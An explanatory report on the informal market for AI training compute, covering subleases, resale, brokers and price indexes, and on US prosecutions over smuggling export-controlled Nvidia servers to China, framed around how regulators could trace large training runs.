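# The informal market for AI training compute and the oversight of large training runs

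## What training compute is and how access to it is normally sold

The informal compute market is the trade in advanced AI chips, or in time on them, outside the ordinary sales of chip manufacturers and large cloud companies. Brokers find buyers for chip time that customers reserved but no longer want. Dealers sell used servers. Data centers rent chips to foreign companies that would need a license to import them, and smugglers carry chips across borders. Some of this trade is illegal. All of it matters to governments because the United States restricts who may obtain the fastest chips, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set safety requirements for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Officials can apply these rules only if they can find out who is using which chips, and for what.

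### How much computing a training run takes

A modern AI model is a long series of mathematical operations that use billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers repeatedly feed it data, measure the error in its outputs and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nearly all of them are multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip that performs thousands of these operations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for computer games. Analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

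Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the formula that links chips to training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of the peak achieved × time

The H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the usual format in training, is about 989 trillion operations a second. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips parameters that developers have set to zero. Nvidia (2024) notes in a footnote to an H100 datasheet that the speed is half as high without sparsity. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the share of peak speed achieved in language-model training at 20 to 60 percent. *Estimation*,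 the method notes of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s if the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed. Over those 7,776,000 seconds, each chip performs 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10^21, operations. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many chips, about 3,250. At 30 percent of peak, the larger run needs about 43,000 chips, and at 50 percent about 26,000. A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only within limits. At 40 percent of peak, the larger run would take more than 19 months on 5,000 H100s, whereas Erben and colleagues find that leading runs usually take two to four. That run uses about 70 million chip-hours, the unit in which data centers bill.

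The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. In a separate breakdown, it found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. The largest contribution came from using more chips, which grew in number by a factor of 1.7 a year, while training time grew by 1.5 and chip speed by 1.4.

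For most language models, training compute can also be estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP this way, and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more careful count. This method and the hardware method normally agree to within a factor of two. But developers treat model designs and dataset sizes as trade secrets, which is partly why Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. A company that supplies the chips can help check a hardware-based estimate without seeing the model, but this depends on knowing which hardware the developer used and who owned it.

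### Why the chips have to sit together

A developer cannot assemble 32,500 chips from idle ones in scattered locations, because the chips must exchange data throughout training. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The developer therefore splits the model across a group of chips, which pass intermediate results to one another at every step, and runs many such groups in parallel on different slices of the data. The groups must regularly combine their adjustments to the parameters before they can continue. Chips do no work while they wait for data, so slow links lower the share of peak performance in the formula.

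Within a server, Nvidia's own links move 900 gigabytes a second in and out of each H100, compared with 128 for the standard PCIe connection. A fast network called InfiniBand can connect the servers. The chips, links, power supply and cooling together make up a cluster. Erben and colleagues list 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, reportedly about 25,000 older A100 chips for OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 2,048 H800s for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies xAI's Colossus as the largest cluster in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of 300 megawatts. At the same cost per chip, the cluster for the 10^26 example would need about $1.1 billion of hardware.

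A thousand small lots of H100 time are worth far less to someone planning a frontier model than one contiguous block. A broker in the informal market with scattered servers will therefore mostly serve customers with smaller jobs, unless methods for training across distant sites improve.

### The ordinary channel and the records it leaves

Nvidia designs its chips and has them manufactured by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. Nvidia then sells the finished chips, often to server makers such as Dell or Supermicro, which typically build eight into one machine. By this point each chip has a serial number, and the sale has produced an invoice and usually a warranty entry. These records link particular hardware to its first buyer.

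If the server leaves the United States, the exporter normally files a declaration in the government's Automated Export System listing the destination and recipient, and must keep its own records for five years. If the chip needs an export license, the license application gives more detail about the recipient. These records describe the transaction as the exporter declared it on the day of shipment, and nobody updates the filing if the server is moved again later.

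The data center operator who receives the machine records it in an asset inventory. The operator also has a building permit and a contract with the power company, both of which are much harder to hide than an inventory. It sells time on the servers, either directly or through a cloud company. A cloud contract and its monthly bill list an account holder, a type of chip and a number of chip-hours, but usually no serial numbers. The supplier can estimate a ceiling on the customer's training compute by multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and a plausible utilization. It cannot easily tell whether the customer used those hours to train one large model, train ten small ones or answer users' questions. Only the model developer, the last party in the chain, has the logs that show which job ran on which chips and how efficiently.

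An investigator trying to trace a finished model to the chips used to train it would have to combine records from perhaps five companies, none of which has a reason to hold the others' data. This is tedious but possible when a large cloud company buys servers from the manufacturer, runs them in its own building and rents them to a well-known developer. Each additional reseller, tenant or shell company adds another set of records, which may be in another country or may not exist.

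### Why chips go by allocation and long contracts

When chips are scarce, prices rise, but suppliers also ration chips directly rather than relying on price alone to reduce demand. Factories for advanced chips take years to build, and Nvidia must reserve manufacturing capacity well ahead, so a higher price adds few chips in the same quarter. A manufacturer that auctioned its output would also risk losing customers it will need when supply loosens, so it has good reason to choose which orders to fill first. The industry calls this allocation, and it tends to favor large, regular buyers over newcomers.

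Long contracts result from how data centers are financed. Operators borrow heavily to buy servers that lose value within a few years, and lenders prefer operators whose customers have promised to pay whether or not they use the chips. Developers accept these terms because they need a whole cluster on a known date. Companies therefore commit to chip time a year or more before they know how much they will need. Some end up with too much, while others can pay but cannot get any from the usual suppliers. Brokers and subleases exist largely because of this mismatch.

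US export rules also reflect the scarcity of chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, sets conditions for a more lenient review of chip sales to China. Companies that want this review must certify that the sales will not delay any order from a US customer. They must also keep shipments of the product to China and Macau to at most half of what they ship to customers in the United States.

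### Compute as a point of oversight

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and 17 colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, makes the fullest case for regulating AI through its hardware. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and a government that tries to control them has to track down copies. Computing power is physical, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make it easier to govern.

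Training compute is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and sits in a building the size of several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and while one person is using the chip's capacity another cannot. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. And it comes from very few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues give Nvidia over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, and name ASML of the Netherlands as the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Those market figures date from 2023 or earlier, and competitors have had time to grow since, but the argument depends only on there being few suppliers.

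Sastry and colleagues derive several possible policies from these properties, including usage reports from cloud companies, an international registry of AI chips and privacy-preserving ways to monitor workloads. They acknowledge that finding a data center does not reveal which models its customers train there, and that controls create an incentive to evade them. They also note that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability requires, and that some dangerous specialized models need little of it. They warn that such policies could reduce privacy, leak trade secrets and concentrate power, and they would exempt small-scale computing.

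The informal market affects the four properties unequally. It has little effect on detectability, because it does little to hide a 40-megawatt building. It does more damage to quantifiability, which Sastry and colleagues use to mean both the capacity of a stock of chips and the training compute of a particular model. An official can get from the first to the second only by knowing who used the chips and for how long, and resale and rental obscure those facts. The market also weakens excludability. The holder of a chip can still cut off a user, but a government that wants this done has to know who the holder is. Supply is concentrated among a few companies only at the point of manufacture, and after the first sale there are thousands of possible holders.

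### Four channels outside ordinary sales

A customer can sublease reserved computing time it doesn't need, perhaps through a broker, and a data center can sell its three-year-old servers to a dealer. Such resale is generally lawful between companies in the same country. The original contract may forbid a transfer without the supplier's consent, but breaking that clause is a private dispute. Export law still applies to resold hardware. Sending a used H100 to China requires the same license as sending a new one, and a sale between two companies inside a foreign country can require a license if the buyer is a restricted party.

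Cross-border diversion means moving a chip to a destination or user other than the one declared or licensed. It is unlawful if the real destination requires a license and the seller has none, whether the method is a false customs declaration, a front company or carrying the chips in luggage. Until 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in an unrestricted country could often buy the chips openly, but BIS then began requiring a license for such purchases wherever the subsidiary is located.

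In overseas rental, a company in China opens an account with a data center in a country such as Malaysia or Japan and trains its model over the network. US export controls developed to cover exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Because the chips don't move when they are rented this way, the practice has mostly been lawful, with exceptions such as support for weapons programs.

The remaining channel combines these, and its legality depends on each step. A trading company might buy servers under a false description of the end user, install them in the declared country and rent them to a developer who could not have bought them. An inspector would then find every chip in the declared country. Or a dealer might lawfully acquire used servers and sell them to someone who exports them without a license. The dealer has broken no law unless it knew, or had good reason to know, what the buyer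 intended.

### US chip controls from October 2022 to January 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS issues its first controls on advanced AI chips, and on computers that contain them, for China. It cites their use in weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revises the chip definitions and extends the license requirement to further countries, with effect from November 17. It also covers companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate.
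- October 2, 2024: BIS opens a streamlined authorization for foreign data centers that accept security conditions, the Data Center Validated End User program.
- January 2025: In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the outgoing Biden administration requires a license for advanced chips to every country, subject to exceptions, and adds controls on the parameters of the most capable closed models. Exporters have until May 15 to comply.
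- May 2025: The Trump administration announces, two days before that deadline, that it will rescind the framework and not enforce it. The earlier controls stay in force.
- January 15, 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security replaces its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The ceiling is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, where TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second times the bit length of the operation; the H100 comes to about 15,800. Buyers must screen their own remote customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples of each shipment. Re-exports to China from third countries, and exports to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, remain under the presumption of denial.

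## Resale, subleasing and brokerage of chips

Much of the lawful trade in the informal market starts when a company has reserved too much chip time and looks for someone to take over the excess. Cloud companies and dealers also sell used servers outright, which creates different problems for officials.

### How a reservation becomes a sublease

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis sorts chip rentals by length in *The Great GPU Shortage*. Rentals under three months, including hourly ones, are often leftover capacity. AI start-ups and smaller labs mostly sign for one to three years, while the largest labs rent clusters of 50 megawatts or more for four or five years. Most large neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) want a commitment of at least one year and prefer two or three.

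Terms were harsher in 2023, when H100s were new and scarce. *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024), a history of the market's first boom and fall, describes operators pushing for contracts of three to five years at more than $4 per chip-hour, typically with half or all of the price paid up front. Start-ups accepted these terms to move up the queue. A company that finished its model, or gave up on it, was left with a cluster it had paid for and no longer needed.

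At $4 an hour each, 512 H100s cost about $17.9 million a year. Subletting them all at $2 would recover about $9 million, and even $1 would be better than leaving them idle. The company can offer the chips back to the operator, which the consulting firm BCG describes as almost the only way for most buyers to recover any money. Otherwise it can approach another developer directly, ask a broker to find one, or list the chips on a marketplace. The new user gets a login to the machines, and no hardware moves. The company normally remains liable to the operator for the full price.

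Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, discussed subleasing servers it had leased from Amazon Web Services, according to the technology news site The Information. The potential customers were other AI developers and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Some of the largest rentals have the same structure. SemiAnalysis finds that big cloud companies commonly sign long contracts with neoclouds and resell the capacity to AI labs. The neocloud can borrow more cheaply because its customer has an excellent credit rating, and the cloud company takes a share of the revenue. The neocloud's customer on paper is therefore the cloud company, not the AI lab that uses the chips, though the parties may not be trying to hide this.

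Subleasing puts idle chips to work and serves customers who could never sign a three-year contract. Some chips sit idle even during a shortage. BCG cites figures from Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud costs, that put some companies' clusters at as little as 5 percent utilization. Renting one server with eight H100s for a week costs $2,688 at $2 per chip-hour and $10,752 at $8. Cheah reports that fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model to its own purpose, usually takes a single server and seldom more than four. One server running for a week at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or a five-thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Rules that made every small sublease slow or expensive would mostly burden people doing work of this size.

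### From surplus to shortage

H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour in 2023, and Cheah recalls prices of more than $8 at the height of the rush. BCG dates the $8 peak to early 2024, but Cheah says several suppliers were charging around $2.85 by then. In August 2024, a customer willing to bid could rent a few chips for days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour.

Part of the explanation is that chips ordered in 2023 arrived at least six months late, after some buyers had changed their plans. Meanwhile, Meta and others had released open models good enough for many companies to fine-tune instead of training their own. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide might want 16 or more H100 servers at once to train a model from scratch, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed. The largest developers were also leaving this market because they were building their own clusters.

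Resale pushed prices down further. Cheah calculated that an operator buying new H100s would lose money over five years if it charged less than $1.65 an hour. A reservation holder that had already paid could charge less and still benefit. The general direction of prices is not in dispute, but these are one participant's estimates, and Cheah benefits from cheap chips because he co-founded a company that runs open models for customers.

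SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40 percent. SemiAnalysis attributes the new demand to AI agents that carry out long tasks such as programming, to image and video generation, and to the spread of open models. Memory chips had also become much more expensive. Server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or dropped projects that would have added supply. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory), half the suppliers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

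To compile the index, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 operators, buyers and sellers every month and takes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the contract prices they report. It checks the result against transaction data, including deals it arranged itself. The survey and deal data include prices that no website lists, but outsiders cannot examine the sample. SemiAnalysis also sells market data and helps labs find chips, so it takes part in the market it measures. The 40 percent rise applies to one chip and one contract length.

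In 2024 companies sublet chips to limit their losses, but in 2026 the shortage meant that anyone with an old, cheap contract could sublet at a profit. SemiAnalysis had heard of renters who were dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. Other customers held on to chips they might not be able to get back, and large labs renewed their H100 contracts. It is hard to say whether subleasing grew or shrank overall.

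Prices were higher still by the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Andreessen Horowitz figures, based on data from the price tracker Ornn, showing that rents rose between January and late October by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 160 percent for the H200. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest hourly prices, for November 28, as $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. EconoTimes does not name the index and calls these prices "implied", so they are only a rough guide. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, but its extra memory is especially useful for running large finished models. Demand for running models, rather than training them, may explain some of the price gap between the two chips.

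### Private prices and a market of unknown size

Most rental contracts are private deals between two companies. SemiAnalysis notes that the parties seldom publish their prices, and that the rates on suppliers' websites often lag contract prices. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53 across 36 listings. It warned that the two measures cover different samples and periods. BCG finds that competing indexes can also give quite different prices for the same chip on the same day.

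Financial companies have tried to fix this. In August 2026 the exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced futures contracts that would pay out according to the rental price of H100s and B200s. Operators could use them to protect themselves against falling rents, and developers against rising ones. The contracts would take their prices from indexes published by Silicon Data. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, said that companies had been paying very different amounts for identical capacity without knowing it. She has a commercial interest in saying so because her company sells pricing data, but her description fits what SemiAnalysis and BCG report.

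CME planned to start trading compute futures on October 5, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, was not ready to approve the contracts. It had asked for public comment in August. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), a law firm's summary of that request, lists opaque pricing and market concentration among the obstacles. In November, 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese account of a Financial Times story, reported that the CFTC would extend its review by at least another 60 days, so trading could begin in early 2027 at the earliest.

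The lack of a public price also makes suspicious sales harder for investigators to spot. Buyers of smuggled chips often pay a premium, and a customer who pays far above the going rate may be one whom ordinary suppliers would refuse. A bank or customs officer who doesn't know the going rate can't tell that such a customer is overpaying.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the size of the sublease market. The CFTC has asked the public how large and how liquid the underlying market for compute is, Markets Media reported. BCG values the whole AI compute market at $360 billion in 2025, but that figure does not separate out subleases. Any estimate would also depend heavily on what counts as a sublease. A total that included the capacity large cloud companies buy from neoclouds and resell to labs could be many times larger than one that covered only start-ups with spare chips.

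### Used servers

A company that sells a used server loses control of its chips, since the buyer can install the server anywhere or resell it. Under a sublease, the chips stay in the same building and inventory, and the operator can lock out a subtenant who breaks the rules. After a resale, the manufacturer's records still identify the first owner, but an investigator who wants to find the third or fourth needs private bills of sale from each company in between.

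Some sellers bought more chips than they needed. Companies that had stocked up on H100s began selling them in early 2024, when the wait for new ones fell from 8–11 months to 3–4, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*. Cloud companies also sell older servers when they replace them, often to dealers who test and refurbish the machines. High rents slow this trade, because an owner who can rent out a chip has little reason to sell it cheaply. An H100 rented out all year at $2.95 an hour brings in about $25,800 before costs.

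On July 17, 2026, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used and refurbished chips, mainly H100s and A100s. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), buyers submit a request, and Compute Exchange matches them with what it calls qualified suppliers, then helps with sourcing, transport and the transaction. The company said that requests had ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. The upper end of that range is comparable to the roughly 32,500 H100s needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days, but Compute Exchange has not said how many requests it filled.

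SiliconANGLE does not mention Compute Exchange checking buyers' identities or keeping a record that would follow a chip after its sale. The company may well do both, since any US seller has legal reasons to find out whether a buyer is on a restricted list. Carmen Li runs both Compute Exchange and Silicon Data, so one executive oversees a marketplace and a leading price index. A broker in that position could give officials unusually good information about the trade if the law required it or the company chose to.

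### Marketplaces for chip time

By 2024, several websites were reselling spare chip time, including Runpod, Together AI, Vast.ai and SF Compute. Cheah describes three pricing methods: a fixed rate, an auction, or an open listing where suppliers from around the world undercut one another. The clusters typically had 8 to 64 servers, or 64 to 512 chips. BCG singles out SF Compute for its built-in option to resell time that customers have bought. Compute Exchange also began as a marketplace for reserved chip time, with more than 100 suppliers. Neither Cheah nor BCG discusses how these companies verify their customers.

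Nvidia runs a matching service called Compute MatchMake. According to Nvidia's *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads*, a customer filters the available capacity by chip, region and date, then requests the amount it wants. If a cloud company certified by Nvidia accepts the request, the two agree on a contract. Only these certified partners can list capacity, so a start-up with spare chips can't use the service to sublet them.

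Nvidia says it verifies both sides but doesn't say which documents it asks for. Customers sign in with a work email through their company's login, which is some evidence of who employs them but doesn't establish who owns the company or what it plans to run. Nvidia also withholds each side's details from the other until "the appropriate stage". Nvidia still gets a record of who asked for which chips, where and when, which is more than it would have if it sold servers to a neocloud and left the neocloud to find tenants. If the customer later sublets the chips privately, the record will still list the original customer as the user.

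### One block of chips, four parties

Suppose that a data center operator rents 1,024 H100s, in 128 servers, to a start-up for one year from October 2025 at $1.70 per chip-hour. In March 2026 the start-up abandons its model, and a broker finds another developer to take the chips for the remaining six months at $2.35 per chip-hour. The prices are SemiAnalysis's figures for October and March.

The developer pays about $10.6 million for the six months. If the broker takes 3 percent, it earns about $300,000. The start-up owes the operator $7.6 million for the same period and keeps about $2.6 million. The start-up gives the developer access to the chips by creating accounts for it or sharing the administrator's password. The operator continues to bill the start-up every month.

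| Party | What it knows about the others | What it knows about the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The start-up's name and payment details. It learns of the broker and the developer only if its contract requires consent to a sublease or somebody tells it. | Which chips are in use, where they are, and how much power and network traffic they use. It can estimate a ceiling on training compute. |
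| Start-up (reservation holder) | The operator and the broker. It knows the developer's name if the two sign a contract directly, but not necessarily who owns the developer. | The number of chips and the dates. It can see the developer's jobs only if it keeps administrator access. |
| Broker | The start-up, the developer and the price. It has no serial numbers unless it asks for them. | What the developer asked for, and any purpose it stated. |
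| Developer (end user) | The company it pays, and usually the region. It may not know who operates the building. | Everything, including the data, the model and the logs. |

If the broker rents the chips itself and then re-rents them, the start-up may never learn the developer's name. The developer may also be a subsidiary set up for this one contract, in which case the broker learns little from its name. With a consent clause, the operator would at least know that somebody new is using its machines. Operators have a commercial reason to want such a clause, because a careless subtenant can damage their reputation or their network, but they have little reason to investigate further as long as the start-up pays on time. Later proposals for customer checks are meant to give them a reason to investigate.

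At 40 percent of peak speed, the 1,024 chips can perform about 6.4 × 10^24 operations in those six months, and a 10^25 FLOP run would take them more than nine months. But a developer can save a partly trained model, copy it to another cluster and continue there. Two consecutive six-month subleases with different operators would be enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Each operator could estimate its own half correctly without knowing about the other, and an official who had only one operator's records might conclude that no 10^25 FLOP run had taken place.

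## How export-controlled chips are diverted to China

In the main US prosecutions for chip smuggling, someone bought servers or chips from an established supplier and took delivery, and the hardware then went to China without the license that US law requires. The sellers and officials who could have stopped it relied largely on documents from the people moving the chips.

Most public evidence about this trade comes from criminal charges. An indictment or criminal complaint contains what prosecutors say they can prove, and the law presumes the defendant innocent. A guilty plea is an admission and leads to a conviction, but it does not prove the allegations against others named in the case.

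### The common route

The buyer has to look like a plausible customer, but some smugglers have used companies with little apparent business. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people in the United States bought Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never taken part in a real estate transaction. They allegedly got 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped two more shipments. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu used Hao Global, a company he founded in 2014 and left inactive until October 2024. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney in Houston, who called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

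Hsu's supplier was the computer maker Lenovo. The Wire China, a business news site, reconstructed the sales from his plea agreement and other court papers. In October 2024 he bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that connect up to eight chips each, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that they were for a customer in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Lenovo relied on the buyer's own statement about the end user, which a seller can verify only by checking it against something the buyer doesn't control. Hao Global's bank records would have helped, since more than $50 million eventually arrived by wire from China, but sellers don't normally see their customers' bank statements. Lenovo says this was a standard domestic sale and that Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

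Because of Hsu's story, Lenovo believed it was selling within the United States, so the first purchase never entered the export system. Other buyers declared Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand as the destination. Most companies there could buy advanced chips without a license until November 2026, when BIS extended its license requirement to these and two other countries, so no official reviewed the sale before the goods left. The seller had the buyer's statement, and the government had at most an export declaration for a country where the servers often did go.

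The chips are then shipped a second time, usually through a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and customs papers for the owner of the goods. US law treats this as a re-export and requires a license if the destination is China. But the forwarder files the new papers in the transit country, where US officials do not automatically see them. Hsu's first chips flew from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. His shipping papers described them as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Such a vague description gives a customs officer little reason to ask which chips are inside.

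Hsu's next order, worth $55.6 million, was supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025. Later shipments went to warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand before the goods were sent on as "adapters". After receiving information about one warehouse in May 2025, BIS sent an undercover agent and removed the chips.

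Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Covering Katy News reports that prosecutors estimate only about $50 million worth reached China. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026. Two other men charged in connection with the scheme, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty.

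Sellers' checks sometimes stop these purchases. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes an attempt in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. The buyers allegedly presented companies in Thailand as the customers. A supplier's compliance controls blocked the order, and a later one for 500 servers also failed. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro had tipped off law enforcement.

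### Super Micro and OBON

Super Micro's compliance team had less success with one customer. Prosecutors say some of the team's own colleagues were directing that customer's orders. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name the customer, but Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand.

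The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at the Thai company what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to the buyer in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Super Micro's internal approval depended on records showing that the buyer was the end user, and the defendants allegedly prepared those records with the buyer's executives. A seller's customer checks depend on sales staff who want to know where the products are going. If a senior salesman is helping the customer, the compliance team may be unaware of a destination that everyone else in the transaction knows.

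The Thai company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all of its purchases from Super Micro, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The Justice Department gives no total for what reached China, but it alleges that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025.

Two inspections failed to expose the scheme. Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. In December 2025, some of the same replicas, with serial-number labels, were allegedly in place for a Commerce Department inspector. Counting servers and reading labels can't establish whether the servers work or are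 the ones the manufacturer sold.

The buyer's electricity supply might have been a better clue. According to Engadget, officials argue that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data center space needed to run so many servers, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation. A power contract is harder to fake than an end-user statement, because the power company has its own copy. Keeping thousands of expensive servers in a warehouse would also be suspicious. Neither a lack of power nor servers in storage would have proved diversion, since a new company may well buy servers before its building is ready.

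Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him on September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

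Super Micro is not a defendant. It terminated Sun's contract and cut ties with Liaw and Chang. In August, after an independent review, it said that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, denies allegations that it received the servers.

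### Greg Lui and Earthmade

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a server reseller near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on September 29, 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought more than $300 million worth of restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents about the end users. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* that the alleged customers included the Chinese government.

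The indictment describes a purchase order to a US manufacturer for 27 servers with H100s, costing about $7.6 million, and a packing list that recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Both documents could have been accurate, but the indictment says one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone on to China. The manufacturer would not normally have seen that email, and the official had no obvious reason to send it to Washington.

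*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. The payments were another possible sign of diversion, because shipping companies usually transport servers and seldom buy them. An intermediary can lawfully pay for a client, so the payments do not prove diversion, but a bank that knew what Earthmade sold could have asked who the client was.

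At the price of that one order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips if each server held eight H100s. The true number could be quite different, because Lui is also accused of exporting older A100s. If a single developer had connected 8,500 H100s in one cluster, it would have had more than twice as many as a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP requires.

Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Together, the charges carry a maximum of 50 years in prison, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. Reporters could not reach him at the time of his arrest and found no lawyer for him in the court records. The charges are allegations, with no plea or conviction on record.

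### Megaspeed

The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation into Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, but has not charged it. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes the New York Times' account of how the company began. In 2023 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore, which committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. By 2025 its imports of Nvidia hardware had reached $4.6 billion, which would make it the largest importer of that hardware in Southeast Asia, according to press investigations cited by C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks.

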